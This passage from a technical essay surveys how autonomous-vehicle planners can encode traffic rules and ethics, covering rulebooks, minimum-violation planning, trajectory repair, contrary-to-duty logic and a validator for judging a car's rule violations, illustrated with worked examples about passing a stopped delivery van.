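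The rule on offsetting victims is harder to apply. A program that minimises expected injuries will sometimes steer toward one person to avoid several, which looks like the offsetting that the rule forbids. A common reply is that a general policy adopted in advance reduces everyone's risk, including that of the eventual victim, whom nobody can identify beforehand. This reply works best if the risks are spread evenly. If the policy regularly shifted risk from people in cars to cyclists, cyclists could reasonably reject it.

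The commission's rules were recommendations, but in 2021 Germany's law on autonomous driving adopted both the priority of human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal features. Engineers working under that law no longer have to decide whether those two principles belong in the classifier, because the principles have become, in Wright's terms, public law. Other ethical principles should become prohibitions in the classifier only if they have similar public authority. Manufacturers can use the rest to choose among lawful actions.

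### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, under which road users have moral claims on how the vehicle behaves. These claims differ in strength, or valence, and the vehicle must respond to them as well as it can, giving more weight to stronger ones. The vehicle's designers can choose among moral profiles, which determine, for example, how it balances its passengers' claims against those of people outside.

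In the van example, a cyclist in the oncoming lane would have a strong claim to have the car wait, because the cyclist is unprotected and could die in a collision. The passenger's claim to arrive on time would be weaker. If the car were already in the oncoming lane and could avoid the cyclist only by braking hard enough to risk bruising the passenger, the cyclist's claim would still prevail. If the car could avoid the cyclist only by driving into a wall at high speed, the cyclist's claim might not prevail, and the result would depend on the moral profile.

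This approach supplies the weights that the many-valued tables lack, but they need a justification. Basing valence on age or social status would violate the German rules and repeat the problem that Wright finds in the Moral Machine experiment. One option is to base valence only on physical vulnerability. A cyclist would then have a stronger claim than a car passenger because the same impact would injure the cyclist more. Valence would reflect the harm an action would cause without ranking the worth of people's lives.

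A further objection is that people can lose part of their claim to protection through their own behaviour. In the trolley cases all the victims are innocent, but on the road a potential victim may have caused the danger, for instance by riding through a red light. Many people would think this matters if the car has to put somebody at risk. But the car would have to establish fault in a fraction of a second, which often takes courts months. It seems safer for the software to ignore fault, except where the law already assigns right of way.

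Comparing claims of different strength ranks the car's actions but does not classify them as prohibited, permitted or obligatory. To prohibit actions, engineers could limit how far the car may disregard a claim, for example by setting a maximum risk of serious injury to a cyclist. Any action that exceeded the limit would be prohibited, however much time it saved.

### Separate ethical modules

Engineers can build ethical principles into the planner's cost function or put them in a separate module that evaluates the planner's proposals. They can test a separate module without the rest of the software and update it when the law changes.

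Such a module can veto actions, as the supervisor does in the framework for human reasons-based supervision. Suppose the planner ranks passing a cyclist with one metre of clearance first, passing with two metres second, and waiting last. A module that requires 1.5 metres removes the first plan but doesn't reorder the other two, so the car passes with two metres of clearance even if waiting would be ethically better.

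A module can also rerank the actions by ethical criteria. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) developed a design of this type for autonomous systems such as unmanned aircraft. A reasoning program selects among plans using an ethical policy supplied to it. They used formal verification to show that the program chooses the most ethical plan available, provided its beliefs about the situation are correct. The proof does not show that the policy itself is right.

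A reranking module can always return its top-ranked plan, even if every plan is bad. A veto module may reject every plan, leaving the planner with none to use, and classification cannot solve that problem. However, a veto module gives a clear reason for each rejection, such as insufficient clearance, and interferes less with the planner.

*Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) arranges the norms in layers, with morality above the traffic rules. This appears to reverse Wright's order, but the two proposals can give the same result in many cases. If an object falls from the van and the car can avoid an injury only by crossing the solid line, a moral layer would favour crossing. The law might too, if a general ban on causing danger overrides the rule about the line. The proposals give different results where the law clearly prohibits an action that the moral layer favours. A car that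 ranks morality above the law would then act illegally, and its manufacturer would need to explain who authorised the principle that led it to do so.

### Interviews with 18 experts

Self-driving cars will face small ethical conflicts far more often than crashes in which somebody must die, though most discussions of their ethics concern such crashes. Suryana and colleagues (2025) used one small conflict, overtaking a cyclist, as a case study in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about the reasons that should guide a car's manoeuvres.

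The experts' answers fell into 13 categories of reasons. For the cyclist, the experts consistently put safety first. They accepted that a car might depart from a traffic rule when following it strictly would undermine something more important. Efficiency, comfort and public acceptance also mattered, but the experts traded these off against one another. Suryana and colleagues propose a framework with the same order of priorities, in which the car may deviate from a rule only within limits.

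A sample of 18 experts is useful for finding out which reasons people consider relevant. If the sample were random, a reason that one expert in ten would mention would have an 85 per cent chance of coming up at least once. A reason that only one in fifty would mention would have a 30 per cent chance, so the list of 13 categories may be incomplete.

The interviews are much weaker evidence of how widely people share these views. Experts on automated vehicles are not a representative sample of road users, and cyclists might be less willing to let a car cross a line or pass close to them. Interviews also record what people endorse on reflection, and the same people may react differently when stuck behind a cyclist. The experts' flexibility about rules also cannot change an action's legal class.

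### Scoring trajectories by human reasons

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), Suryana and colleagues use a function to measure how well a trajectory satisfies each person's reasons, and they assign each person an adjustable weight. A balance function penalizes trajectories that entirely neglect someone's reasons. The method evaluates trajectories from an existing planner, so engineers can use it as a separate module.

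The following invented scores, from 0 to 1, show how it might work when a car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid line. We leave the balance function out of the averages and assume the law sets no minimum passing distance.

| Trajectory | Cyclist (safety) | Road authority (compliance) | Passenger (time) | Average, equal weights | Average, cyclist counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
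| Stay behind | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pass closely within the lane | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Cross the line and leave plenty of room | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, the close pass scores highest, although it is by far the worst for the cyclist. A balance function can correct this type of result. Counting the cyclist twice puts the close pass last, but the trajectory that breaks the law then scores highest.

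The method lets engineers see such trade-offs and which weight changed the order. It does not establish which weights are right, and the experts' preference for safety is too general to determine whether the cyclist should count twice or ten times as much as the passenger. Good scores on other criteria can also offset a zero for compliance, so if the law is to limit the car's choice, a program has to assign the legal class before it averages the scores.

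## How the classes constrain the planner

Each deontic class affects the planner's search for a trajectory differently. A prohibition acts as a hard constraint that removes every trajectory that violates it. In the earlier example, the prohibitions on crossing the solid line and driving on the pavement removed 140 of the 200 trajectories. An obligation requires every remaining trajectory to have some feature, such as staying behind the van. The norms allow any choice among optional trajectories, so the planner can pick the smoothest of the remaining 60, or the one that best prepares the car to move off.

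### Obligations with a deadline

In standard deontic logic, an obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it, so obligations also rule out trajectories. For a planner, the two differ in when a violation occurs. The planner can reject a trajectory at the point where a wheel crosses a line it must not cross, but a car that must return to its lane within eight seconds violates nothing until the eight seconds are over. If the planner looks only three seconds ahead, every trajectory it generates seems to comply, including those that make it impossible to return in time.

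*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with a prohibition that begins farther along the road. A car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the car travels at 25 m/s and the truck at 22 m/s, and the car has to gain another 30 metres before it can move back in, it needs ten more seconds and covers 250 metres in that time. A planner that looks three seconds ahead doesn't take account of the sign until the car is 75 metres away. Unless the car can still brake and drop back behind the truck, it will pass the sign while overtaking.

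In the paper's solution, the car responds as soon as its sensors detect the sign, so that it moves back to the right in time. More generally, a planner has to check whether the car could still comply after each trajectory ends, and reject the trajectory if it could not.

### Checking during generation or afterwards

Engineers can build the rules into how the planner generates candidates, so that it never proposes a prohibited one. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2022) do this with "free space", a stretch of road ahead in which a vehicle may move. In each cycle, a central program allocates free space to every vehicle, and each vehicle chooses a speed at which it can stay inside its own. Bozga and Sifakis write traffic rules as formulas that limit speed, then use those formulas to derive limits on the free space. At a red light, for example,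 the free space could end at the stop line.

They prove that the resulting behaviour is safe with respect to the rules if the vehicles stay within their free spaces and the central program allocates spaces that do not overlap. The proof suits a system in which one program coordinates all the traffic. On the street with the van, nobody allocates free space to the cyclist, so the car would have to predict where the cyclist will go.

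A planner can also remove whole manoeuvres before it calculates any trajectories. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the rules for the current scene in a database and disables the manoeuvres they forbid, such as lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone. At the solid line, the planner would avoid generating 100 trajectories that it would later reject. But if the law has an exception for obstructions and the database lacks it, the planner never generates the lawful crossing, and no later check can restore it.

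Filtering after generation avoids that problem, because the component checks each complete trajectory. A common type of planner generates a few hundred trajectories, ranks them by comfort and similar criteria, and checks them in that order until one passes. But it can choose only from the trajectories it has generated. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a car was about to enter a junction without giving way. None of the planner's first 270 trajectories was acceptable. The researchers had to raise the number to 5,508 before the planner found one that let the car stop in time.

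### Repairing the chosen trajectory

Lin and colleagues propose repairing an unlawful trajectory instead of starting again. Their program keeps the first part of the plan and changes the rest as late as it can while still satisfying the rule. It works as follows:

1. A monitor finds the moment at which the planned trajectory first breaks a rule.
2. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, selects which part of the rule to satisfy. It tries the parts that seem easiest to change first.
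3. The program estimates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating, steering or holding the speed would still achieve this.
4. From that moment on, it calculates the reachable set, which contains the states the car can get into while complying.
5. It looks for a smooth trajectory inside the reachable set and checks the result against the rule. If this fails, the solver tries another way of satisfying the rule.

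In one example, a car is about to cross a stop line without stopping for the required three seconds. The formula for this rule is true if any one of five conditions holds throughout. The solver first chose a condition about where the line had been a moment earlier, which no manoeuvre can change. It then chose "the stop line stays in front of the car". The violation would have occurred after 3 seconds, and the program calculated that the car could keep to its original plan for 2.4 seconds before braking.

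Lin and colleagues compared repair with two ways of replanning, using 150 scenarios from recordings of German traffic in which a vehicle had broken a rule. One was the sampling planner just described, and the other translated the rules into a mathematical optimisation problem. The success rates below cover the 150 scenarios, but each computing time comes from a single example.

| Rule violated | Repair | Replanning by optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
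| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several highway rules at once | 98.5%, 127 ms | 97.7%, 1,708 ms | 98.4%, 1,408 ms |
| Stop line | 98.9%, 88 ms | 69.7%, 699 ms | 67.0%, 218 ms |
| Priority at a junction | 75.0%, 193 ms | 33.3%, 2,401 ms | 32.4%, 1,812 ms |

On highways, repair was faster than the optimisation method but hardly more successful. At junctions it was much more successful, partly because the researchers set up the optimisation method in a way that forced it to represent the area where two vehicles' paths cross as a crude polygon, which often left no room for a lawful trajectory. Over all the scenarios, a repair took 114 milliseconds on average and more than 96 per cent of repairs took less than 200, which fits easily into a half-second planning cycle.

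The program returns only trajectories that have passed the final check, so a failed repair doesn't lead the vehicle to carry out an unlawful plan. But in a quarter of the priority cases it returned nothing. According to Lin and colleagues, in some of the recorded scenes the vehicle could no longer comply, and in others the program's simplifications were at fault. For example, it tests a stricter version of the rule than the law contains.

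The program also ran in a Volkswagen van whose planner did not account for the formalised traffic rules. The repaired trajectory made the van stop at a marked line, where it stood for about five seconds instead of three because the sensor software was slowing down the computer. This shows that the method can run in a real vehicle, but a single stop line is a much easier test than a junction with other traffic.

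### Should traffic law be a constraint or a cost?

All of these methods treat traffic rules as constraints that a plan must satisfy. Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Autonomes Fahren*, question this approach because people do not drive as if traffic laws were absolute constraints. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour, and cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to come to a complete halt. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that human drivers treat traffic laws as costs, which they weigh against safety, traffic flow and their own hurry.

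Suppose the delivery van will stand for another 60 seconds. If the car waits, it blocks the traffic behind it for the full 60 seconds. If it passes through the empty oncoming lane, it spends 2.5 seconds over the solid line and blocks nobody. An engineer sets the penalty at 10 points for each second over the line and 1 point for each second of blocked traffic.

| | Wait | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
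| Time over the line | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| Time blocking traffic | 60 s | 0 s |
| Total cost | 60 | 25 |
| Choice by total cost | | ✓ |
| Choice if the line rule ranks strictly above blocking | ✓ | |

With these weights, the car passes whenever the expected wait exceeds 25 seconds. A higher weight on the line would only raise that threshold. A strict ranking removes the threshold, because the planner compares time over the line first and considers blocked traffic only to break a tie. The car then waits for as long as the van stands there.

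Both results look wrong in some cases, which is a reason to consult the law before choosing weights or ranks. If the code has an exception for stationary obstructions, the 2.5 seconds over the line are not a violation and should carry no penalty. Passing is then the better option under either method. If there is no exception, passing is prohibited regardless of the 25-point total.

Gerdes and Thornton's evidence shows how people drive but doesn't establish that the law allows it. A car that passes double-parked vehicles as other drivers do would be predictable and wouldn't hold up the traffic behind it. But its manufacturer would have decided in advance to break the law on every such street, whereas a human driver makes that choice in a single case and may be fined for it. The argument for costs is stronger when a car can't satisfy all its constraints at once. Gerdes and Thornton point out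 that such a dilemma is mathematically an infeasible problem, and that each added constraint makes a dilemma more likely.

A common compromise is the soft constraint. The planner treats a rule as binding as long as some trajectory satisfies all the rules, and replaces it with a very high penalty only when none does. Different penalties for different rules create a hierarchy. For the van, this gives a different answer from the total of 25 points. If blocking traffic only carries a penalty, waiting violates no binding rule, so the car waits. The weight on the line would matter only if the car had no lawful option.

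### Rulebooks

Weights are hard to set because each one affects every comparison it appears in. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead. They reported using the method on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r assigns a trajectory x a number r(x) that measures how badly x violates the rule, and zero means full compliance.

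*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines trajectory x as at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), x does better on some higher-priority rule r′ (r′(x) < r′(y)).

Suppose the rule about the line ranks above the rule against blocking traffic. Waiting is worse on blocking, with 60 seconds against 0, but better on the line, with 0 against 2.5. No higher rule makes up for passing's worse result on the line, so waiting is better overall.

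*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) allows two rules to be equally important or incomparable, so the order doesn't have to rank one above the other. Engineers can then leave a priority open when nobody has settled it, for instance between the Dutch prohibitions on causing danger and on impeding traffic. But if neither the line rule nor the blocking rule has priority, waiting and passing are incomparable too, and something outside the rulebook has to decide between them.

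Both papers describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank, which is a little misleading because the comparison contains no weights. If the rules have equal rank, the comparison can't rank waiting against passing until an engineer decides how many seconds of blocked traffic are as bad as one second over the line. Manas and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting rules into classes of equal importance and ranking the classes, so that any two rules can be compared.

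### Planning for the smallest violation

If engineers rank all the rules from most to least important, the planner can compare trajectories the way a dictionary orders words. It compares how much each trajectory violates the most important rule and moves on to the next rule only if the violations are equal. This is called lexicographic ordering, and using it to find the least bad trajectory is called lexicographic minimum-violation planning.

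A strict ranking of rules makes the planner very sensitive to small differences. Suppose the car can pass the van now and spend 2.51 seconds over the line, or wait 20 seconds and then spend 2.50 seconds over it. If the line rule ranks highest, the planner makes everyone wait 20 seconds to reduce the time over the line by 0.01 seconds.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sorting violations into grades. They write each rule in signal temporal logic, which scores how badly a trajectory breaks the rule, and divide the range of possible violations into intervals. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can then get the same grade, and exceeding it by 10 km/h a worse one. Zero violation always has its own grade, so a small violation never ranks equal to compliance.

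In their main example, which resembles the delivery van case, a vehicle has broken down in the car's lane and the planner compares five trajectories. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. Higher grades are worse.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
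| Passes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets farthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined cost is 32 times the collision grade, plus 4 times the progress grade, plus the lane grade. This weighted sum still preserves the strict order. The worst lane grade adds 3, so leaving the lane can never outweigh one grade of progress, which adds 4. The worst progress and lane grades together add 27, less than the 32 for one collision grade. This works only because the grades have an upper limit. In the 60-second example, no fixed weight was enough because the cost of blocking traffic could grow without limit.

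With a single number to minimise, the planner can use a simple search. It tries about a thousand variations of a trajectory, shifts toward those with the lowest values, and repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with twelve ranked rules, the search took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51 per cent of the scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their trajectories were almost equally good.

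A time of 0.38 seconds just fits into a half-second planning cycle, but Halder and colleagues measured it on a powerful workstation and have not yet tested the planner in a vehicle. They also looked only three seconds ahead and assumed that all other road users move at a constant velocity. As the overtaking example shows, a car can run out of lawful options just after those three seconds.

The order of the rules matters more than any of these details, and Halder and colleagues use two different orders. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the car passes. In the list of twelve rules, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last, so a car following that list would probably stay behind the broken-down vehicle. The researchers chose both orders to test a planner, not to represent a traffic code, but a manufacturer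 that copied either one would also be choosing whether its cars cross solid lines.

### When every candidate is prohibited

Halder and colleagues intend minimum-violation planning as a last resort. In their design, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies all the rules, and a repair program like Lin's may then try to correct the planner's trajectory. The minimum-violation planner starts only if both fail. Both can fail because another driver has broken a rule, the rules are too strict, or the software has assumed something false.

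Behind the van, all the candidates, including waiting, are prohibited if the code also prohibits stopping in the lane and makes no exception for stops forced by traffic.

Before breaking a rule, the planner should check that no lawful trajectory exists. Sampling can't establish this, as the search that needed 5,508 trajectories shows. Reachable sets give better evidence. Lin and colleagues calculate sets that are somewhat too large, so an empty set proves that the car cannot comply in the chosen way from the chosen moment. The car might still be able to comply in another way or by changing course earlier. Their program can therefore also report failure when a lawful trajectory exists, but it records which ways of complying it has tried.

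If the planner finds no lawful trajectory, the car can take the least bad one, stop, or hand over to a person. Which trajectory is least bad depends on how the rules are ranked. The car waits if the ban on stopping ranks lowest, and crosses the line if the line rule ranks lowest and the oncoming lane is empty. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve such a manoeuvre, since the car would be breaking a rule on purpose. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A human operator could have time to assess the scene while the car is stopped behind the van, but not while it is braking toward a junction.

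Engineers often plan for a minimal-risk stop, in which the car stops where it endangers people least. This is sensible if a sensor fails and driving on would be reckless. It doesn't help behind the van, where the car has already stopped and stopping is one of the actions the code prohibits. Elsewhere, stopping can be the worst option. If the traffic ahead halts while the car is on a level crossing, and the only way off the tracks is over a solid line, stopping and crossing the line are both prohibited, but stopping is more dangerous because a train can't steer around the car. Stopping in front of an ambulance on a narrow street is a less extreme case of the same problem.

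Stopping needs a class and a rank like any other candidate action. If engineers treat it as a default outside the norms, the software will choose it without comparing it with the alternatives. The fail-safe manoeuvre in Halder's design has the same limitation, because avoiding a collision doesn't make a manoeuvre lawful.

If the car hands over to a person who needs ten seconds to understand the situation and take control, it covers about 140 metres at 50 km/h before anyone is driving it. This delay doesn't matter behind the van, but it might on the level crossing. A handover also doesn't make any action lawful, since the solid line normally applies to human drivers too. Handing over helps when the software has the facts wrong. For example, a person might see a police officer waving the car across the line, which makes crossing it permitted or even obligatory.

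When every available action is prohibited, a stationary car that endangers nobody can ask a person what to do and wait for the answer, even though waiting is technically a violation. A moving car has to choose the least bad trajectory immediately, and that may be to stop. In both cases the component should keep reporting the chosen action as prohibited, because a violation may create further duties and somebody may later have to answer for it.

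### What classes add to a ranked list

A ranked list from which a planner can always choose the least bad trajectory also contains some of the information in the deontic classes. A trajectory with zero violation of every legal rule is permitted, one with a positive violation of any rule is prohibited, and a program can derive the obligations from the permitted trajectories as before.

This works only if the list separates legal rules from all others. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* explains that a "rule" in a rulebook can also represent comfort, efficiency or a user's preference. A car that brakes slightly harder than its passenger likes then has a positive violation score, just like a car that crosses a solid line. Marking each rule as legal or non-legal would solve this problem and amounts to adding the classes "prohibited" and "permitted".

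Explicit permissions are harder to add to a ranked list of rules. Suppose engineers want the car to cross the line to pass stationary vans, as the law of some country allows. They could rank the rule against crossing the line below the rule against blocking traffic. But that ranking would apply whenever the two rules conflict, so the car would also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor, which the exception for stationary vehicles doesn't cover. An explicit permission would change the result only in the scenes it describes.

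Priorities can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing autonomous vehicles, sorts its rules into categories such as safety, road compliance, progress and comfort, so that engineers can reorder whole categories without ranking every pair of rules again. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above road compliance, and the ambulance may temporarily drive against the flow of traffic. This is the right movement, but the list still records a violation, even if the law exempts ambulances on duty and therefore permits it. An ordinary car that did the same thing illegally would get the same violation score.

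Ranked lists, however, give an answer even in conflicts for which nobody has written an exception. Halder and colleagues point out that engineers could in principle write an exception for every conflict, such as allowing a car to use a bicycle lane to avoid a crash, but that there are usually too many combinations to list. Legislators face the same difficulty, and no traffic code has an exception for every case in which obeying it would be foolish. A ranking also measures how serious a violation is, whereas the label "prohibited" is the same for a wheel on the line and a car in the path of a cyclist.

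The two methods work well together if the planner applies the classes first. It takes explicit permissions into account, removes the trajectories that are still prohibited, and chooses among the rest by comfort and progress. If every trajectory is prohibited, it ranks them by how badly they break the rules. In a country with an exception for obstructions, the car behind the van would pass when the oncoming lane is clear and record no violation. In the Netherlands it would wait, and the engineers would not have to guess how many seconds of delay would justify crossing a solid line.

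## Rule-breaking by the vehicle and who judges it

After a car breaks a rule, its planner still needs an instruction for what to do next, and someone may have to decide whether to hold the manufacturer responsible. Standard deontic logic cannot supply that instruction because it describes only what happens when the car meets all its obligations.

### What a car ought to do after running a red light

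After a violation, a car needs instructions called contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to return to its own side after unlawfully crossing a solid line. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that four seemingly consistent statements about such duties contradict one another in standard deontic logic. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and doesn't go.

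The same puzzle arises at a red light. Let s mean "the car stops before the line" and d mean "the car drives on through the junction".

1. The car ought to stop: O(s).
2. It ought to be that if the car stops, it does not drive on: O(s → ¬d).
3. If the car fails to stop, it ought to drive on and clear the junction: ¬s → O(d).
4. The car fails to stop: ¬s.

By axiom K, the first two statements imply O(¬d), so the car ought not to drive on. The last two imply O(d) by ordinary logic, so it ought to drive on. Axiom D rules out having both obligations. Yet the four sentences describe a common mishap and seem consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the fault must lie in the formulas, the logic or our intuitions.

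Rewriting the formulas removes the contradiction but makes one of the statements useless. If a programmer writes the third statement as O(¬s → d), to match the form of the second, it already follows from O(s) by the inheritance rule. So does O(¬s → ¬d), so the logic gives no useful guidance for a car that has just run the light. If the programmer instead writes the second statement as s → O(¬d), the formula is true because the car did not stop, whatever the traffic code requires.

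A better solution is to make the condition part of the obligation. Let O(q | p) mean "given p, q is obligatory". The logic now ranks possible worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. For the red light, the ranking could look like this:

| What the car does | Rank |
| --- | --- |
| Stops and stays behind the line | 1 (best) |
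| Fails to stop and clears the junction | 2 |
| Fails to stop and halts in the junction | 3 |
| Stops, then drives through on red | 3 |

The best world overall is one where the car stops, so stopping is obligatory when no condition is given. Among the worlds where it stops, the best is the one where it stays put, which gives O(¬d | s). Among the worlds where it fails to stop, the best is the one where it clears the junction, which gives O(d | ¬s). The duty to drive on and the duty not to drive on hold under different conditions, so they don't conflict.

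Logicians call systems of this type dyadic deontic logics. Van der Torre and Tan apply one to contrary-to-duty puzzles by splitting the reasoning into two phases. A program may combine obligations in the first phase and weaken them in the second, for example from "stop" to "stop or mount the pavement". It can't combine obligations after weakening them, so two conflicting duties no longer make everything obligatory.

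Programmers still have to decide which condition the planner should use. If they let it drop the condition whenever the condition is true, the old contradiction returns. It is safer to include only what the car can no longer change. Once the car is past the line, no trajectory includes stopping before it, so the planner should use O(d | ¬s) and clear the junction. If the car is still 40 metres away and its current plan is to keep going, the software should not treat that plan as a fact. Otherwise it would conclude that the car will fail to stop and therefore ought to drive on, which would make the plan to break the rule a reason for breaking it.

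The same method works on the street with the van. If the car is halfway past the van when the software detects that the line is solid, every possible trajectory involves some time on the wrong side. A hard constraint would rule them all out, and least-violation planning would then choose among them. A conditional obligation adds a duty to return to the correct side, and the component can report that duty along with the original violation.

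### Exceptions, justifications and excuses

A record that the car broke a rule doesn't show whether anybody did anything wrong. Lawyers and philosophers commonly separate justifications from excuses. A violation is justified if breaking the rule was right in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but nobody deserves blame. A listed exception differs from both because the rule never prohibited the action.

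Passing a red light to let an ambulance through could be prohibited, permitted or obligatory for a car, depending on the traffic code and the facts.

| | Listed exception | Justified violation | Excused violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why the car crosses | An ambulance is behind it, and the code lets or makes drivers give way | An ambulance is behind it, but the code has no such exception | The software mistakes a breakdown lorry for an ambulance |
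| Class under the code | Permitted or obligatory | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| What a judge has to settle | Whether the ambulance was there | Whether the benefit outweighed the danger | Whether the mistake was reasonable |
| What may need changing | Nothing | The code | The software |

Manas and Paschke wrote the ambulance case into their formula as an exception, so a car that crosses complies with the rule. Sartor and Wyner, working with the UK Highway Code, list the need to let an emergency vehicle pass among the circumstances that may mitigate a violation. The same trajectory could therefore be logged as compliant under the first system and as a violation under the second.

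A general legal defence, such as necessity, complicates the middle column because the crossing may turn out to have been lawful if a court accepts the defence. But the court decides this afterwards, on evidence the car may not have had. The component can't assume the defence will succeed, so the safest course is to label the crossing prohibited and record the reason separately.

Excuses are harder to apply to a car than to a driver. We excuse a driver who was dazzled or misheard a siren because people have limits they can't do much about, but a manufacturer can often correct the limits of its cars. The first time the software mistakes a breakdown lorry for an ambulance, the manufacturer may have a good excuse. By the twentieth time, the earlier mistakes have given the manufacturer ample warning, so the excuse is much weaker, even if each car performed as well as its software allowed.

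### Sartor and Wyner's validator

Sartor and Wyner's 2025 framework uses three components to judge violations, modelled on how the law treats human drivers. The vehicle decides what to do, roadside detectors identify violations, and a validator decides whether a violation deserves a penalty.

The vehicle's driving software proposes an action, and a logic component checks it against rules from the Highway Code. The programmers write these rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog. The component receives the vehicle's beliefs about the scene, such as "the traffic light is red", and its intention, such as entering the junction. It then queries whether the vehicle can enter, and if the light is red, the answer should be no. The component logs the scene, the query and the answer.

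A detector, such as a speed camera, records only the violation, such as running a red light, and has no access to the car's reasons. It reports the violation to the validator, which has the same rules as the car and acts as a police officer or judge. The car supplies its type and status, its view of the surroundings and a trace of the reasoning behind the action. The validator looks first for a valid exception and then for mitigating circumstances, such as a pedestrian who stepped into the road. It treats each violation separately and keeps no history.

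This division is useful because a camera can detect that the car crossed the line without determining why, and the reasons go to a component that can evaluate them. But most of the evidence about those reasons comes from the car. If its software wrongly detected an ambulance, the trace will show an ambulance, and the validator would need another source, such as the emergency service's records, to find the mistake.

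#### Any reason counts as an exception

Besides beliefs and intentions, each vehicle has a "justification", which is its overall goal, such as rushing a patient to hospital. Sartor and Wyner use it to handle situations that nobody listed in advance. In their sample code, a vehicle must stop at a stop sign unless it has an exception. One clause creates an exception for emergency vehicles, and another does so for any vehicle that has a justification, whatever that justification is.

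A car whose justification is "the passenger is late for work" would therefore have no duty to stop. The clause turns every claimed justification into an exception before anyone has assessed it. The validator applies the same rules, so it would find that the exception holds and that the car violated nothing, and it would have nothing to weigh.

Programmers could fix this by keeping the car's obligation to stop and adding a separate rule about mitigation. Driving on would still be a violation, and the validator would accept it as justified only if the reason was on an approved list or a person had reviewed the violation. Sartor and Wyner describe this part of the code as work in progress, so they may well change it.

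#### A budget of penalty points

The second part of their design works like penalty points on a driving licence. Each vehicle starts with a number of tokens. Before breaking a rule, the program checks that the vehicle has a duty, that violating it carries a penalty, and that the vehicle has enough tokens to pay. It then subtracts the penalty and lowers the vehicle's willingness to take risks:

new willingness = willingness − (penalty ÷ tokens) × willingness

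Suppose a car starts with 12 tokens and a willingness of 0.8, and loses 3 tokens for every violation. The formula uses the car's token count before each deduction.

| | Tokens left | Willingness to break rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 12 | 0.8 |
| After one violation | 9 | 0.6 |
| After two | 6 | 0.4 |
| After three | 3 | 0.2 |
| After four | 0 | 0 |

The car's willingness to break a rule falls in exact proportion to its remaining tokens, so it gets more careful as they run out, much as a driver might when close to losing a licence. But as long as the car has enough tokens for a violation, the program allows it, and the code for this decision doesn't test whether the reason was good. The program treats a prohibition as something to trade off, like a planner that weighs seconds over the line against seconds of delay.

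The budget can also prevent a justified violation. A car that has used up its tokens to save time has none left when it needs to cross a red light to make way for an ambulance. Deducting tokens only for unjustified violations would avoid this. Sartor and Wyner write in their description of the validator that each *confirmed* violation loses the car points, but the sample code subtracts them as soon as the car decides to break the rule, before any camera or validator is involved.

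A separate safeguard is supposed to keep violations harmless. If the vehicle perceives another road user it might hit, it follows the rules that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it may apply the rules more flexibly. The safeguard fails if the delivery van hides a cyclist, because the car would treat the oncoming lane as empty and might cross into it.

Points also work differently for a fleet. When a human driver loses a licence and stops driving, that driver's bad habits leave the road. If 3,000 cars run the same software and each has 12 tokens, the fleet can commit 12,000 three-token violations before every car runs out. It would make more sense to assign the points to the software version or the manufacturer.

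Sartor and Wyner present the framework as a proof of concept. They have not formally defined how a vehicle's justification affects its intentions, and they leave liability open. The system runs on lists of separate scenes and in two simulators, NetLogo and CARLA. Sartor and Wyner do not report how often a car broke rules, how often the validator judged correctly, or how long a query took. They plan to collect these measurements later.

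### What the law requires of driverless cars

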